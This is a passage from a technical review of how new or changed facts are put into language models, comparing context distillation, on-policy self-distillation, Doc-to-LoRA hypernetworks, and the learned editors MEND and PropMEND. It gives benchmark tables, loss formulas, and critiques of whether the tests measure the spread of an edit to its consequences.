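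| Right | Other entities', with the right name in front | 26.7 | −4.3 |
| Right | Right | 25.3 | −5.7 |

Prompting the teacher with the wrong definition left the model worse than no edit, even with the right continuations. When the definition was right, replacing the continuations with unrelated sentences still produced three quarters of the full improvement, as long as those sentences began with the entity's name. Most of the information must therefore come from the teacher's prompt. The continuations mainly provide places where the teacher's predictions differ from the student's.

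This helps explain why a small model can generate its own transfer set, even though it gets many things wrong. One of GPT-Neo's continuations dates the debut of NewJeans, a South Korean girl group from 2022, to November 2007. Fine-tuning on that sentence would teach the false date. In distillation, the date matters only as far as the definition changes the teacher's predictions about it, and the definition gives no date.

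Relevant and varied continuations still help. In a separate comparison, ten updates on the same continuation gave a perplexity of 25.3, while ten updates, each on a different continuation, gave 23.5. Most of that improvement came with the second continuation, and going beyond five added little. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) belongs to a later group of methods in which the student generates the training text as it learns.

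### Many entities at once, and facts that replace others

Padmanabhan and colleagues taught models between 10 and 150 entities together by pooling and shuffling the entities' continuations. Distillation lowered perplexity throughout this range, whereas MEMIT raised it beyond 25 entities. Locality held up on GPT2-XL but got worse on GPT-Neo, a model of similar size. The entities were learned in one joint training run, which is easier than sequential editing because the model keeps training on every entity until the end.

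The method did less well on CounterFact, where the edits contradict facts the model has already learned. The table shows results for GPT2-XL on 150 edits. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, and the paraphrase score is the same measure for reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the percentage of unrelated subjects for which the model still gives the true object the higher probability. This version of the neighbourhood test is strict because each prompt begins by stating the edit ("The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Louvre is in"), and even the unedited model scores 53.7%.

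| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 19.3 | 23.7 | 53.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 92.0 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.3 | 42.7 | 40.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 95.3 | 13.8 |
| Distillation | 79.3 | 68.0 | 22.8 |

Distillation failed to establish a fifth of the edits, yet it lowered the neighbourhood score by 31 points. Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect that blatantly false statements harm other knowledge more than true statements about new entities do. The low efficacy may simply be because a teacher with "Paris" in its weights and "Rome" in its prompt still gives Paris a good deal of probability, and the student learns to do the same.

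Real changes are a fairer test of updating than false ones. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026), which shares an author with the 2023 paper, tests the 2023 method again on newer models. The training text was 5,000 synthetic news articles about changes to known entities, and the test was 500 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options include outdated facts. For each method, the researchers chose the learning rate that gave the best score without lowering instruction-following, mathematics or coding results by more than about five points. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

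| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | 2023 method | DiSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 26.4 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 42.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.5 | 36.3 | 32.1 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 32.6 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

The 2023 method beat fine-tuning on two models and lost to it on the other two, so its clear advantage on new entities did not carry over to changed facts. DiSC, the new method, did best on all four. It trains on the articles themselves instead of generated continuations. The teacher reads an article from the beginning. The student sees single sentences from it without the preceding text, and trains to match the teacher's predictions within those sentences. But the questions mainly test whether a model remembers what the articles say, so even DiSC's scores provide little evidence about propagation.

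### A teacher that changes during training

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, designed a method (ICE) for cases where the teacher doesn't fully follow its prompt. Their loss has two parts,

L = L_FT + λ KL( p(x | c, q) ‖ p(x | q) ).

The first part is ordinary fine-tuning on the new answer to a question q. The second uses a context c, a statement of the new fact written by GPT-4, and trains the model's output distribution without c (the student) to match its distribution with c (the teacher). Both distributions come from the current weights, so the teacher changes during training. As fine-tuning makes the new answer more probable, the teacher also assigns it more probability, which gives the student a better target. Gradients flow only through the student, which keeps the teacher from drifting towards the student's old answers.

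Qi and colleagues tested ICE on Llama-2-7B-chat with a score called portability, which covers both reworded questions and questions about consequences. On three datasets, ICE scored 55.5% to 73.5%, one to two points above the best fine-tuning baseline. Its locality was three to five points higher.

The ablations of ICE cast doubt on whether the context helps. With a fixed teacher, portability was about the same with the context as without it (53.3% and 53.8% on one dataset, 70.1% and 69.9% on another). With a changing teacher, the context raised portability by six to ten points, but mostly because results without it were so poor. A version with a fixed teacher and no context came within four points of full ICE on portability and beat it by about nine on locality.

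ICE also kept its accuracy through more than a thousand sequential edits. However, Qi and colleagues tested each edit only right after making it, so they showed that the model could still learn new facts but didn't measure whether it retained earlier ones.

### Question-answer pairs as the training text

*Self-Updatable Large Language Models by Integrating Context into Model Parameters* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SELF-PARAM, which replaces the continuations with question-answer pairs. An instruction-tuned model writes the pairs from a passage of text, and the student learns to match the teacher, which has the passage in its prompt. Training also includes unrelated sentences from a pretraining corpus, to protect the model's other abilities. Wang, Liu and colleagues estimate that the procedure takes about twice as much compute as fine-tuning.

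They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The table shows the share of the prompt's gain that SELF-PARAM achieved, calculated from those scores, for passages taught one at a time or in batches.

| Model | One passage | 100 passages | 500 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 97% | 101% | 104% |
| Mistral-7B | 56% | 76% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73% | 77% | 79% |

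The share did not shrink as the number of passages grew. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the same question-answer pairs gave F1 scores 11 to 14 points lower than SELF-PARAM's, which suggests that matching the teacher's full distribution adds something the questions alone don't. When Mistral-7B learned twenty passages one after another, its F1 fell to about 0.30, compared with 0.14 for the untrained model.

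These shares are higher than those on ECBD, but the task is easier. A typical question asks what percentage of bank branches willingly disclose their fees, and the passage gives the figure. The generated pairs can also cover the tested facts. SELF-PARAM's results are therefore mainly evidence that a model can recall facts when they are worded differently.

### How much propagation these tests measure

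The answer appears in the definition for 92 of the 170 questions in Entity Inferences, so a model can answer many of them by copying. In ECBD this is true of only 29 of the 1,000 sentences, but many of the others still require little inference. In one, the cause of the Mosquito Fire is undetermined and the fire service lists it as "under ___". A model can fill in "investigation" without knowing anything about that fire.

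Both benchmarks also name the entity in the test sentence and mostly concern entities the model barely knew before. By contrast, the question about the prime minister's birth year doesn't name Burnham, and the model previously learned that Starmer holds the office. Continuations about Burnham don't train the student to recall him from the words "the UK prime minister". An operator could write the definition about the office instead, but neither benchmark tests this kind of two-step question.

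Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on multi-hop questions in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*. They distilled paragraphs from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The model wrote up to 100 training questions about each paragraph separately, so it never practised combining facts from different paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test questions answered correctly.

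| Model | Before | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Retrieved paragraphs in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.0 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 79.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.5 | 68.8 | 73.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.8 | 51.8 | 59.1 | 73.5 |

Distillation achieved 68% to 78% of the improvement from putting retrieved paragraphs in the prompt. That is a good result for questions that differ from the training questions, but it required a lot of training text. With 100 questions per paragraph and ten paragraphs per test question, Llama-3-8B's training set could contain a million questions. The facts also come from Wikipedia and don't contradict anything the models had learned. Llama-3-8B scored 53% before distillation, which suggests that it had already learned many of these facts, and training may have made them easier to recall.

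The same kind of training on other documents lowered Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 38.3% to 34.0%. When the training data also included general instructions, with the original model's responses as targets, the score fell only to 37.2%.

The gap between distillation and prompting remains wide in more recent work. In *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B scientific papers one at a time and asked it questions about each. The model's F1 score was 0.148 before training and 0.764 with the paper in the prompt. Distillation on a fixed set of the teacher's answers reached 0.442, or 48% of the prompt gain, and having the teacher write new answers during training raised this to 0.515, or 60%. Matching the teacher's full distribution was not always better than plain fine-tuning on its answers. Fine-tuning scored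 0.485 on Llama-3.1-8B, above distillation on the fixed set, but on Qwen3-8B it scored 0.373 against 0.409 for distillation.

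## Distilling on the model's own answers, and predicting the update in one pass

Most of these distillation methods train the student on text it did not generate. When the student later answers questions, however, it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake can lead to text unlike anything in its training. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning and Speculative Self-Distillation therefore have the student generate some or all of the training text. Doc-to-LoRA addresses a different problem, the computation needed to train on every new document. It uses a second network to predict the weight change that distillation would have produced.

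### Who writes the training text

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes an answer with the source text in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions along that answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer without the source text. The teacher then reads that answer with the source text in its prompt and gives its own probabilities for each next token. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the next token.)

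Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, describe both with one loss,

L = E[ 1/|y| × Σ D( π_T(· | x, C, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ], where the sum runs over the tokens t of y.

Here x is the question, C the source text, y the answer, π_T the teacher, π_θ the student and D a divergence such as KL. The formula is the same for off-policy and on-policy distillation, except that the average E is over the teacher's answers in off-policy distillation and over the student's in on-policy distillation.

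Suppose the student is asked where Andy Burnham works and has generated "Andy Burnham works in". It is about to add "Manchester", but the teacher, which has the fact that he is prime minister in its context, gives "Downing" a higher probability. On-policy training corrects the student at the point where it would go wrong. But if the student does generate "Manchester", the sentence is now about Manchester and the new fact hardly helps the teacher predict the rest of it, so the remaining tokens teach the student very little.

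### Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) in January 2026, in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Each training step works as follows.

1. The student reads a question x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher reads the same question with a demonstration c, which in the knowledge experiment is the source article plus a correct answer. Its prompt asks for a response of its own, so that it does not just copy the demonstration.
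3. The program compares the two models' distributions at every token of y and updates the student to reduce the difference.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's.

The loss is

The loss is L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) ) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c) ], where the expectation is over answers y from the student.

This is the reverse KL divergence, with the student's distribution first. The forward KL divergence, which the 2023 distillation method uses, puts the teacher's first. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked better in practice. A frozen teacher gave worse results than the moving one, and using the student's current weights for the teacher made training unstable.

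SDFT was expected to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning because its target stays close to what the model already does. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on somebody else's wording as well as the new content. SDFT's teacher is nearly the same model with extra text in its prompt, so it keeps most of the model's habits. On a task about choosing software tools, the teacher got every example right, and its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Earlier studies had linked smaller KL divergence from the original model to less forgetting.

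The knowledge experiment used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, including the Myanmar earthquake and Hurricane Melissa, all of which happened after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training data ends. The articles totaled about 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 wrote question-answer pairs about them, which made a training set about five times as large. Direct questions were about details of an event, such as the regions the earthquake affected. Indirect questions depended on the articles without referring to them, such as "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?" The table shows accuracy in percent.

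| Method | Direct, every detail right | Direct, incomplete answers allowed | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on the question-answer pairs | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The untrained model scored zero, so a method's share of the prompt gain is its score divided by the score with the article in the prompt. SDFT achieved 98% of the gain on both the direct questions (by the strict measure) and the indirect ones, while fine-tuning achieved 88% and 80%, respectively. The last row is a demanding comparison because an ideal retriever always supplied the correct article.

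The indirect questions test a form of propagation, because the model has to identify an event from a description, which is harder than recalling a detail of a named earthquake. But an article about a disaster may well mention the aid that followed, so some answers could come straight from the text. The disasters were also new to the model, so it had no old answer to overcome. A change of prime minister would be a harder test, because the article would be less likely to state the consequences and the model would already have an old answer.

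SDFT also depended on good answers in the teacher's prompt. When the teacher had only the article, strict accuracy on direct questions fell from 89% to 75%, which was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. An operator who has only a news report would first need another model to write questions and reliable answers about it.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much of its earlier abilities the model lost after learning new skills, but not after the knowledge experiment. The figures below are averages over six general benchmarks, on which the model scored 65.5% before this training.

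| Skill taught | After fine-tuning | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 60.2 | 65.4 |

The averages conceal some damage. After the chemistry training, SDFT's score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, though fine-tuning's fell to 35.3%.

SDFT uses about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and takes four times as long, mainly because the student has to write new answers during training. It also needs a model that makes good use of its prompt. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored lower than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. The student can also pick up habits such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it has no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixes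 this.

### Why on-policy training can fail on new facts

Cho and colleagues got the opposite result when they taught models scientific papers. On-policy distillation with reverse KL achieved 39% of the prompt gain on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 48% for off-policy distillation on a fixed set of answers. On Qwen3-8B the shares were 27% and 46%.

Their explanation starts with how strongly each loss raises the logit of a token. Under forward KL, as before, the push is the teacher's probability q minus the student's probability p. Under reverse KL it is

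p × [ ln(q/p) + KL(student ‖ teacher) ].

The factor p at the front shrinks the push to almost nothing when the student gives the token a very low probability, which is typical of a new fact. The table repeats the earlier "Downing" example, where the teacher's probability was 0.60, and adds a case where the student gives the word almost no probability. In that case the difference goes to other words, and the probability of "Manchester" stays the same.

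| Student's probability of "Downing" | Push under forward KL | Push under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.008 |

Even with forward KL, on-policy training, which uses the student's own answers, has a second problem. Suppose a document gives a code as ABCD and the student begins its answer with X. Every later token then follows X, so the student gets no practice at continuing A, AB or ABC until it has learned the first letter. Cho and colleagues tested this with random codes that a model could not have known. With forward KL, off-policy training stayed close to perfect at every length, while on-policy training collapsed once the codes were longer than a few dozen tokens.

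They also varied the loss and the writer separately on questions about biomedical papers, scoring Llama-3.1-8B from 0 to 1 by how highly it ranked the right answer. When the student wrote the answers, forward KL raised the score from 0.324 to 0.450. When the teacher wrote them instead, still with forward KL, the score was 0.464. The choice of loss mattered much more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers. This may explain most of the conflict with SDFT, since Shenfeld and colleagues also preferred forward KL in practice. SDFT also gave its teacher the correct answer.

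### Speculative Self-Distillation

Speculative Self-Distillation (SSD), which Talaei and colleagues published in November 2026, generates answers with the student model but takes a token from the teacher wherever the two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Both models predict each token from the answer so far. SSD usually measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The forward KL loss applies to every token, whichever model it came from.

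For the word after "Andy Burnham works in", the divergence is about 0.24. With a threshold of 0.2, the teacher would write the next word, probably "Downing", and the student could then be trained on the rest of a relevant sentence. With the threshold of 0.5 that Talaei and colleagues used for their Wikipedia test, the student would write the word itself. Training is nearly off-policy at a very low threshold and fully on-policy at any threshold above 0.69.

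The method targets the weakness in the Manchester example. On the Wikipedia test, the average loss per token along the student's own answers fell from 1.5–2.0 near the start to about 0.5 by the 75th token. The loss stayed higher along the teacher's answers. Off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth of the tokens that on-policy training needed, but on-policy training eventually did better.

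The next table compares SSD with on-policy distillation on Qwen3-4B. Supervised tokens are the answer tokens that contribute to the loss over all of training.

| Test | Held-out questions | Reduction in supervised tokens | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo about a fictional company | 100 | 48% | −1.35 |
| Wikipedia article | 100 | 38% | +0.08 |
| Chemistry questions | 507 | 69% | +0.15 |

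On the chemistry questions, training time fell from about 414 minutes to 130, although SSD used a second GPU to run the teacher. Talaei and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the same held-out questions on which they report accuracy, so all the accuracies may be slightly too high.

The Wikipedia test of knowledge updates covers a single article, about Cyclone Ditwah, with 1,129 training questions and 100 test questions of the same kind. The teacher's prompt contained only the question and its correct answer, not the article. The result shows that SSD can teach a model to recall a text more efficiently, but it provides no evidence about propagation because the test doesn't include consequences.

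SSD also seemed to cause less forgetting. After training on the chemistry questions with SSD, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.4 points on six general benchmarks, compared with 4.5 after on-policy distillation and 6.6 after off-policy distillation. However, SSD used a lower learning rate than the other methods here, which may account for part of its advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues had measured a loss of only about one point for SDFT with the same model and task. The discrepancy between the two groups' results is as large as SSD's advantage over on-policy distillation.

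Cho and colleagues developed a similar method that also changes the loss. As the student and teacher disagree more, the teacher gradually gains influence over the writing and the loss shifts towards forward KL. The method achieved 67% of the prompt gain on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the improvement remained even when the teacher had only 2% to 3% of the influence over the writing, so a few tokens seem to contain most of what the student has to learn.

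### A multi-hop test of on-policy distillation

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* applies on-policy distillation to MQuAKE's counterfactual edits. When Li, Zhang and colleagues first forced an unedited Qwen2.5-7B to begin its answer with the new fact, it went on to contradict that fact in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also contained a story explaining the change, the figure fell to 6.6%. In the running example, the story would describe Labour's change of leader.

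Their method, CODE, gives this story to the teacher. The teacher writes several answers to a single-hop question about the edited fact, and the student is fine-tuned on the one that makes the new object most probable. The student then writes its own answers and is trained to match the teacher's predictions on them, using forward KL. The initial fine-tuning brings the two models' predictions close enough for this on-policy training to be stable.

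CODE reached up to 75.3% accuracy on two-hop questions, although its basic version trained only on single-hop ones. This is much better evidence of propagation than a test on one article. But the models wrote out their reasoning, so they didn't have to do the second lookup silently. The best score in any setting was 83.5%, and some settings added multi-hop questions to the training data. The method also needs a plausible story for every edit, which is easy to find for a change of government but has to be invented for a counterfactual.

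### Doc-to-LoRA

All these methods retrain the model for each new set of facts. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) do most of that work in advance by training a hypernetwork to turn any document into a low-rank adapter. The hypernetwork takes the document itself as input, whereas MEND's takes a fine-tuning gradient.

1. The unmodified language model reads the document, and the system records the hidden states of all its tokens at every layer.
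2. For each layer, eight learned query vectors pick out information from those hidden states through attention. This reduces a document of any length to eight vectors.
3. An output network turns the vectors into the thin matrices A and B of a rank-8 adapter.
4. The system adds BA to a weight matrix in that layer's feed-forward block. The model can then answer questions without the document.

For long documents, the hypernetwork makes a separate adapter for each chunk of up to 8,000 tokens, and the system adds them together.

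Training minimises the usual distillation loss, but over many documents at once,

min over φ of E[ KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x) ) ],

where c is a document, H(c) is the weight change that the hypernetwork produces from it, and φ is the hypernetwork's own weights. The language model's weights θ stay fixed. The training data contained about 3.2 million documents and passages, most of them with ten generated questions each. Slides that Charakorn and colleagues presented at the ICML 2026 conference describe a larger set of 20 million texts with five question-answer pairs each.

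Training the hypernetwork for Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, took about five days on eight H200 GPUs, or 960 GPU hours. Once trained, the hypernetwork processes a new document in less than a second, but each language model needs its own hypernetwork. The table shows results on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each score is a percentage of the model's score when the documents are in the prompt.

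| Method | Relative score | Time per example |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1 | 40 s |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 85.7 | 0.2 s |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5 | 465 s |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4 | 73 s |

The first row is an upper limit, since nobody knows the user's question in advance. Including its initial training, Doc-to-LoRA would use less total GPU time than distillation on 25 questions after about 7,400 documents. Distillation would probably outperform Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of questions per document, as Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge, but it would then take far longer.

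The relative scores make the results look stronger than they are. With the documents in its prompt, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.339 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answer, so Doc-to-LoRA's 85.7% of that score is about 0.29. Relative scores also count what the model could answer without the document. On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA recovered 84% of the prompted model's recall of the answer words, but 79% of the gain from putting the passage in the prompt. Results on other long documents were weaker. On MultiFieldQA, Doc-to-LoRA reached 48% of the prompted score, compared with 53% for distillation on 25 questions.

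SQuAD measures recall of a passage. 2WikiMultihopQA also requires the model to combine facts, but the documents supply all of them, so it doesn't test whether a model can join a new fact to one it already knew, as the question about the prime minister's birth year does. The later *Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to a model with 284 billion parameters, but its main test, predicting the tokens in unseen documents, is an even simpler form of recall. The model predicted 84.9% of the tokens correctly with the adapter, about 22 percentage points more than without it.

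*Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) examined errors on SQuAD, where Gemma-2-2B scored 0.755 with the published adapters and 0.882 with the passage in the prompt. On the questions that only the prompted model got right, 46% of the adapted model's wrong answers matched the answer to another question about the same passage, compared with 10% for the unmodified model without the passage. The adapter had evidently stored some of the passage's content but had not reliably linked each fact to the right question.

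The adapters also affect answers to questions unrelated to the document. Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the model SQuAD questions without their passages. It scored 0.096, compared with 0.201 when the sentence was in its prompt and 0.211 after ordinary distillation. They suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the document, because all its training questions were.

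Adding more documents makes the interference worse. Derehag combined the adapter for a relevant document with those for fifteen irrelevant ones. Even with the irrelevant adapters limited to the first eight layers, the score was only 0.111. An operator who stored each fact edit as its own document would therefore need a way to select the right adapter for each question, much as a memory editor selects a sentence.

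Documents that contradict the model's existing knowledge also cause failures. *The Override Gap*, a paper by Cheng and colleagues that Derehag cites, attributes these failures to the adapter's effect being roughly equally strong for every document, so a firmly established old fact could outweigh the new one. Increasing the adapter's effect in selected layers improved accuracy.

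## Learned editors: from MEND to PropMEND

Doc-to-LoRA computes a weight change directly from a document. An older family of learned editors starts from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would apply and corrects it. Fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, so the model may learn one wording of the new fact and miss another, or give the new answer where it doesn't belong. A hypernetwork trained on thousands of other edits can turn the same gradient into a better update, but what it learns depends on its training objective. MEND's objective rewards correct answers to paraphrases of the edited question, while PropMEND's rewards correct answers to questions about the new fact's consequences.

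### A gradient made of two vectors

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition). The main obstacle was that a network that maps the gradient of a large weight matrix to a new update would itself be enormous.

A linear layer multiplies its input vector u by a matrix W, so each output is yᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼuⱼ, summed over j. If L is the loss and δᵢ is the derivative of L with respect to yᵢ, the chain rule gives

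∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢuⱼ.

The gradient from one token is therefore δuᵀ, the outer product of two vectors. If u = (2, 0, 1) and δ = (0.5, −1), for example, the gradient's rows are (1, 0, 0.5) and (−2, 0, −1). The two vectors determine every entry, so an editor can transform them instead of the matrix.

A 1,000 by 4,000 layer takes in 4,000 numbers and puts out 1,000. Its gradient has 4 million entries, but u and δ together have 5,000. Even a linear map from the full gradient to a new pair of vectors would need 4 million × 5,000 weights, or 20 billion. A linear map from the old pair to the new pair needs 5,000 × 5,000, or 25 million. MEND reduces the number of weights further by writing each map as a product of two thin matrices.

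The hypernetwork g applies two such maps in turn:

h = z + σ(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁z + b) + o₁),

g(z) = h + σ(s₂ ⊙ U₂V₂h + o₂).

Here z is u and δ joined into one vector, with each component rescaled to a common range. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Layers of the same shape share the matrices U and V, while the scales s and offsets o differ from layer to layer. The matrices U₁ and U₂ start at zero, so that g(z) = z and training begins from the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. On a small GPT-2 model, starting from random values instead cut the success rate of edits from 86% to 27%, and leaving out the rescaling cut it to 2%.

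### What MEND's training rewards

In the running example, MEND makes an edit as follows.

1. The model reads the question x ("Who is the prime minister of the UK?"), and the program computes the loss on the new answer y ("Andy Burnham"), which is −log p(y | x). It stores the input u of every matrix it may edit.
2. Backpropagation gives the vector δ for each of those matrices.
3. The hypernetwork turns each pair (u, δ) into a new pair (ũ, δ̃).
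4. The program updates each matrix to W̃ = W − α δ̃ũᵀ, where α is a step size learned for that layer. If the text has several tokens, it adds up their outer products first.

This is the inner step. During training, the program follows it with an outer loss, which measures how well the edit worked:

L = 0.1 × [−log p_W̃(y | x′)] + KL( p_W(· | x_loc) ‖ p_W̃(· | x_loc) ).

The paraphrase x′ might be "Who is the UK PM?", and x_loc is a randomly chosen question, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. The first term is small if the edited model gives the new answer to the paraphrase, and the second is small if the edit doesn't change the answer to x_loc. The program adjusts only the hypernetwork to reduce this loss, then discards the edited weights and draws another practice edit.

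Suppose two edited models both answer "Andy Burnham" to the paraphrase and give the same answer about Messi, but one correctly gives 1970 as the prime minister's birth year and the other still gives 1962. Their losses are identical because no term depends on the birth year, so training does not push the hypernetwork towards the correct one. If the random question happened to be about the prime minister's birth year, the KL term would even favour the wrong model, because it would penalise any move away from 1962.

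MEND worked well at the task it was trained for. On GPT-J, its edits succeeded 88% of the time, including on reworded prompts, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. It also harmed the model's predictions on other text only about a quarter as much as fine-tuning did. Training the hypernetwork took less than a day on one GPU, even for models with over 10 billion parameters.

Mitchell and colleagues recognised that their tests didn't cover implied answers, such as whether a model taught that Boris Johnson is prime minister would also answer that he is not a private citizen. MEND's low multi-hop score on MQuAKE later showed that its edits often failed to carry through to such answers. The KL term also protected nearby facts poorly. After an edit to the president of Mexico, a small model named the new president as vice president too. The term relied on randomly chosen questions, which are usually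 too remote from the edit to train the hypernetwork to limit the edit's effects.

### PropMEND puts the consequences in the loss

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, kept MEND's architecture and changed three things. The most important is the outer loss, in which P questions about consequences replace the paraphrase:

L = 0.1 × [−(1/P) Σ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ)] + KL( p_W(· | x_loc) ‖ p_W̃(· | x_loc) ).

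For the Burnham edit, q might be "In what year was the prime minister of the UK born?" and a would be 1970. The two models that scored the same under MEND's loss now get different scores. Training the hypernetwork requires such questions and answers for every practice edit. Once trained, it needs only the text of the new fact.

PropMEND also changes the inner loss. MEND computes it only on the answer, given a question, whereas PropMEND computes it on all tokens of the fact, as in ordinary language-model training. PropMEND can therefore take any text as input, including a short passage that contains several facts.

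PropMEND also edits more layers than MEND, including lower ones. MEND's standard settings change the feed-forward matrices of the top three layers, while PropMEND changes those of the top 12 of 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B and roughly the upper half of the 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This fits the layer-order account of failed propagation.

The new loss doesn't specify how the edited model should reach an answer. A hypernetwork could lower the loss by writing Burnham into the weights in a form that the next lookup can use. It could also write the answer 1970 directly, if it had learned during training which answers go with which people.

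### RippleEdits and the answers that can be copied

Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdits, with Llama-3.2-1B as the edited model. They pooled the benchmark's three subsets, then used 3,686 edits to train the hypernetwork and 500 others to test it. Unlike the benchmark's original tests, theirs used the same questions for every method, including many that depend on facts the model never knew.

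For 31.9% of the test questions, an accepted answer appears word for word in the edit. The rate varies greatly between the six kinds of test.

| Test | Answers that appear in the edit |
|---|---|
| Subject aliasing | 100% |
| Compositionality II: reaching the edit from another subject | 100% |
| Preservation | 81.9% |
| Logical generalisation | 55.2% |
| Compositionality I: one step beyond the new object | 11.7% |
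| Relation specificity | 3.2% |

The overall figure understates the problem because more than a third of the questions are on relation specificity, which tests locality rather than propagation. In the four tests of propagation, 1,373 of 2,959 questions (46%) have a copyable answer, so a model that has learned to repeat the new object can pass them without any reasoning.

Liu and colleagues report even more copying in MQuAKE-Remastered, where a preliminary check found the answer in the edit every time.

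The next table separates questions with copyable answers from non-verbatim questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers and could give partial credit, so the figures are scores out of 100, not percentages of correct answers. The last column covers non-verbatim questions whose answers the edit should not change.

| Method | Copyable answers | Non-verbatim questions | Unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
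| No edit | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEND, standard settings | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| MEND, trained on RippleEdits | 63.5 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |
| Fact in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |

Fine-tuning and MEND raised the score by more than 50 points on verbatim questions, whose answers can be copied from the edit, and lowered it slightly on non-verbatim ones. Averaging the two scores would have made both methods look like fairly good editors. On non-verbatim questions, PropMEND scored 22.4, while the best earlier method, MEMIT, scored 12.7. A version of MEND trained on the same RippleEdits edits as PropMEND, but with paraphrases as its targets, scored only 8.2. More relevant training data was therefore not enough without PropMEND's new objective.

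PropMEND scores the same as the model with the fact in its prompt, so its share of the prompt gain is 100%. But this small model uses its prompt poorly, scoring only 36.7 on questions whose answer was in the prompt. When Liu and colleagues instead required an accepted answer to appear word for word, the unedited model scored 4.0% on non-verbatim questions, the prompted model 12.4% and PropMEND 17.3%. This raises PropMEND's share to 158%, although the edited model still gets more than four in five of these questions wrong.

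The last column of the table shows that PropMEND raised the score on answers that should stay the same from 27.7 to 35.4, although locality requires only that the score not fall. Knowing that Prince has a new sibling doesn't help a model name his mother, so the hypernetwork must be adding something besides the new fact, perhaps skill at this benchmark's kinds of question, which appeared throughout its training. If so, the same skill may account for part of the 13-point gain on non-verbatim questions about consequences.

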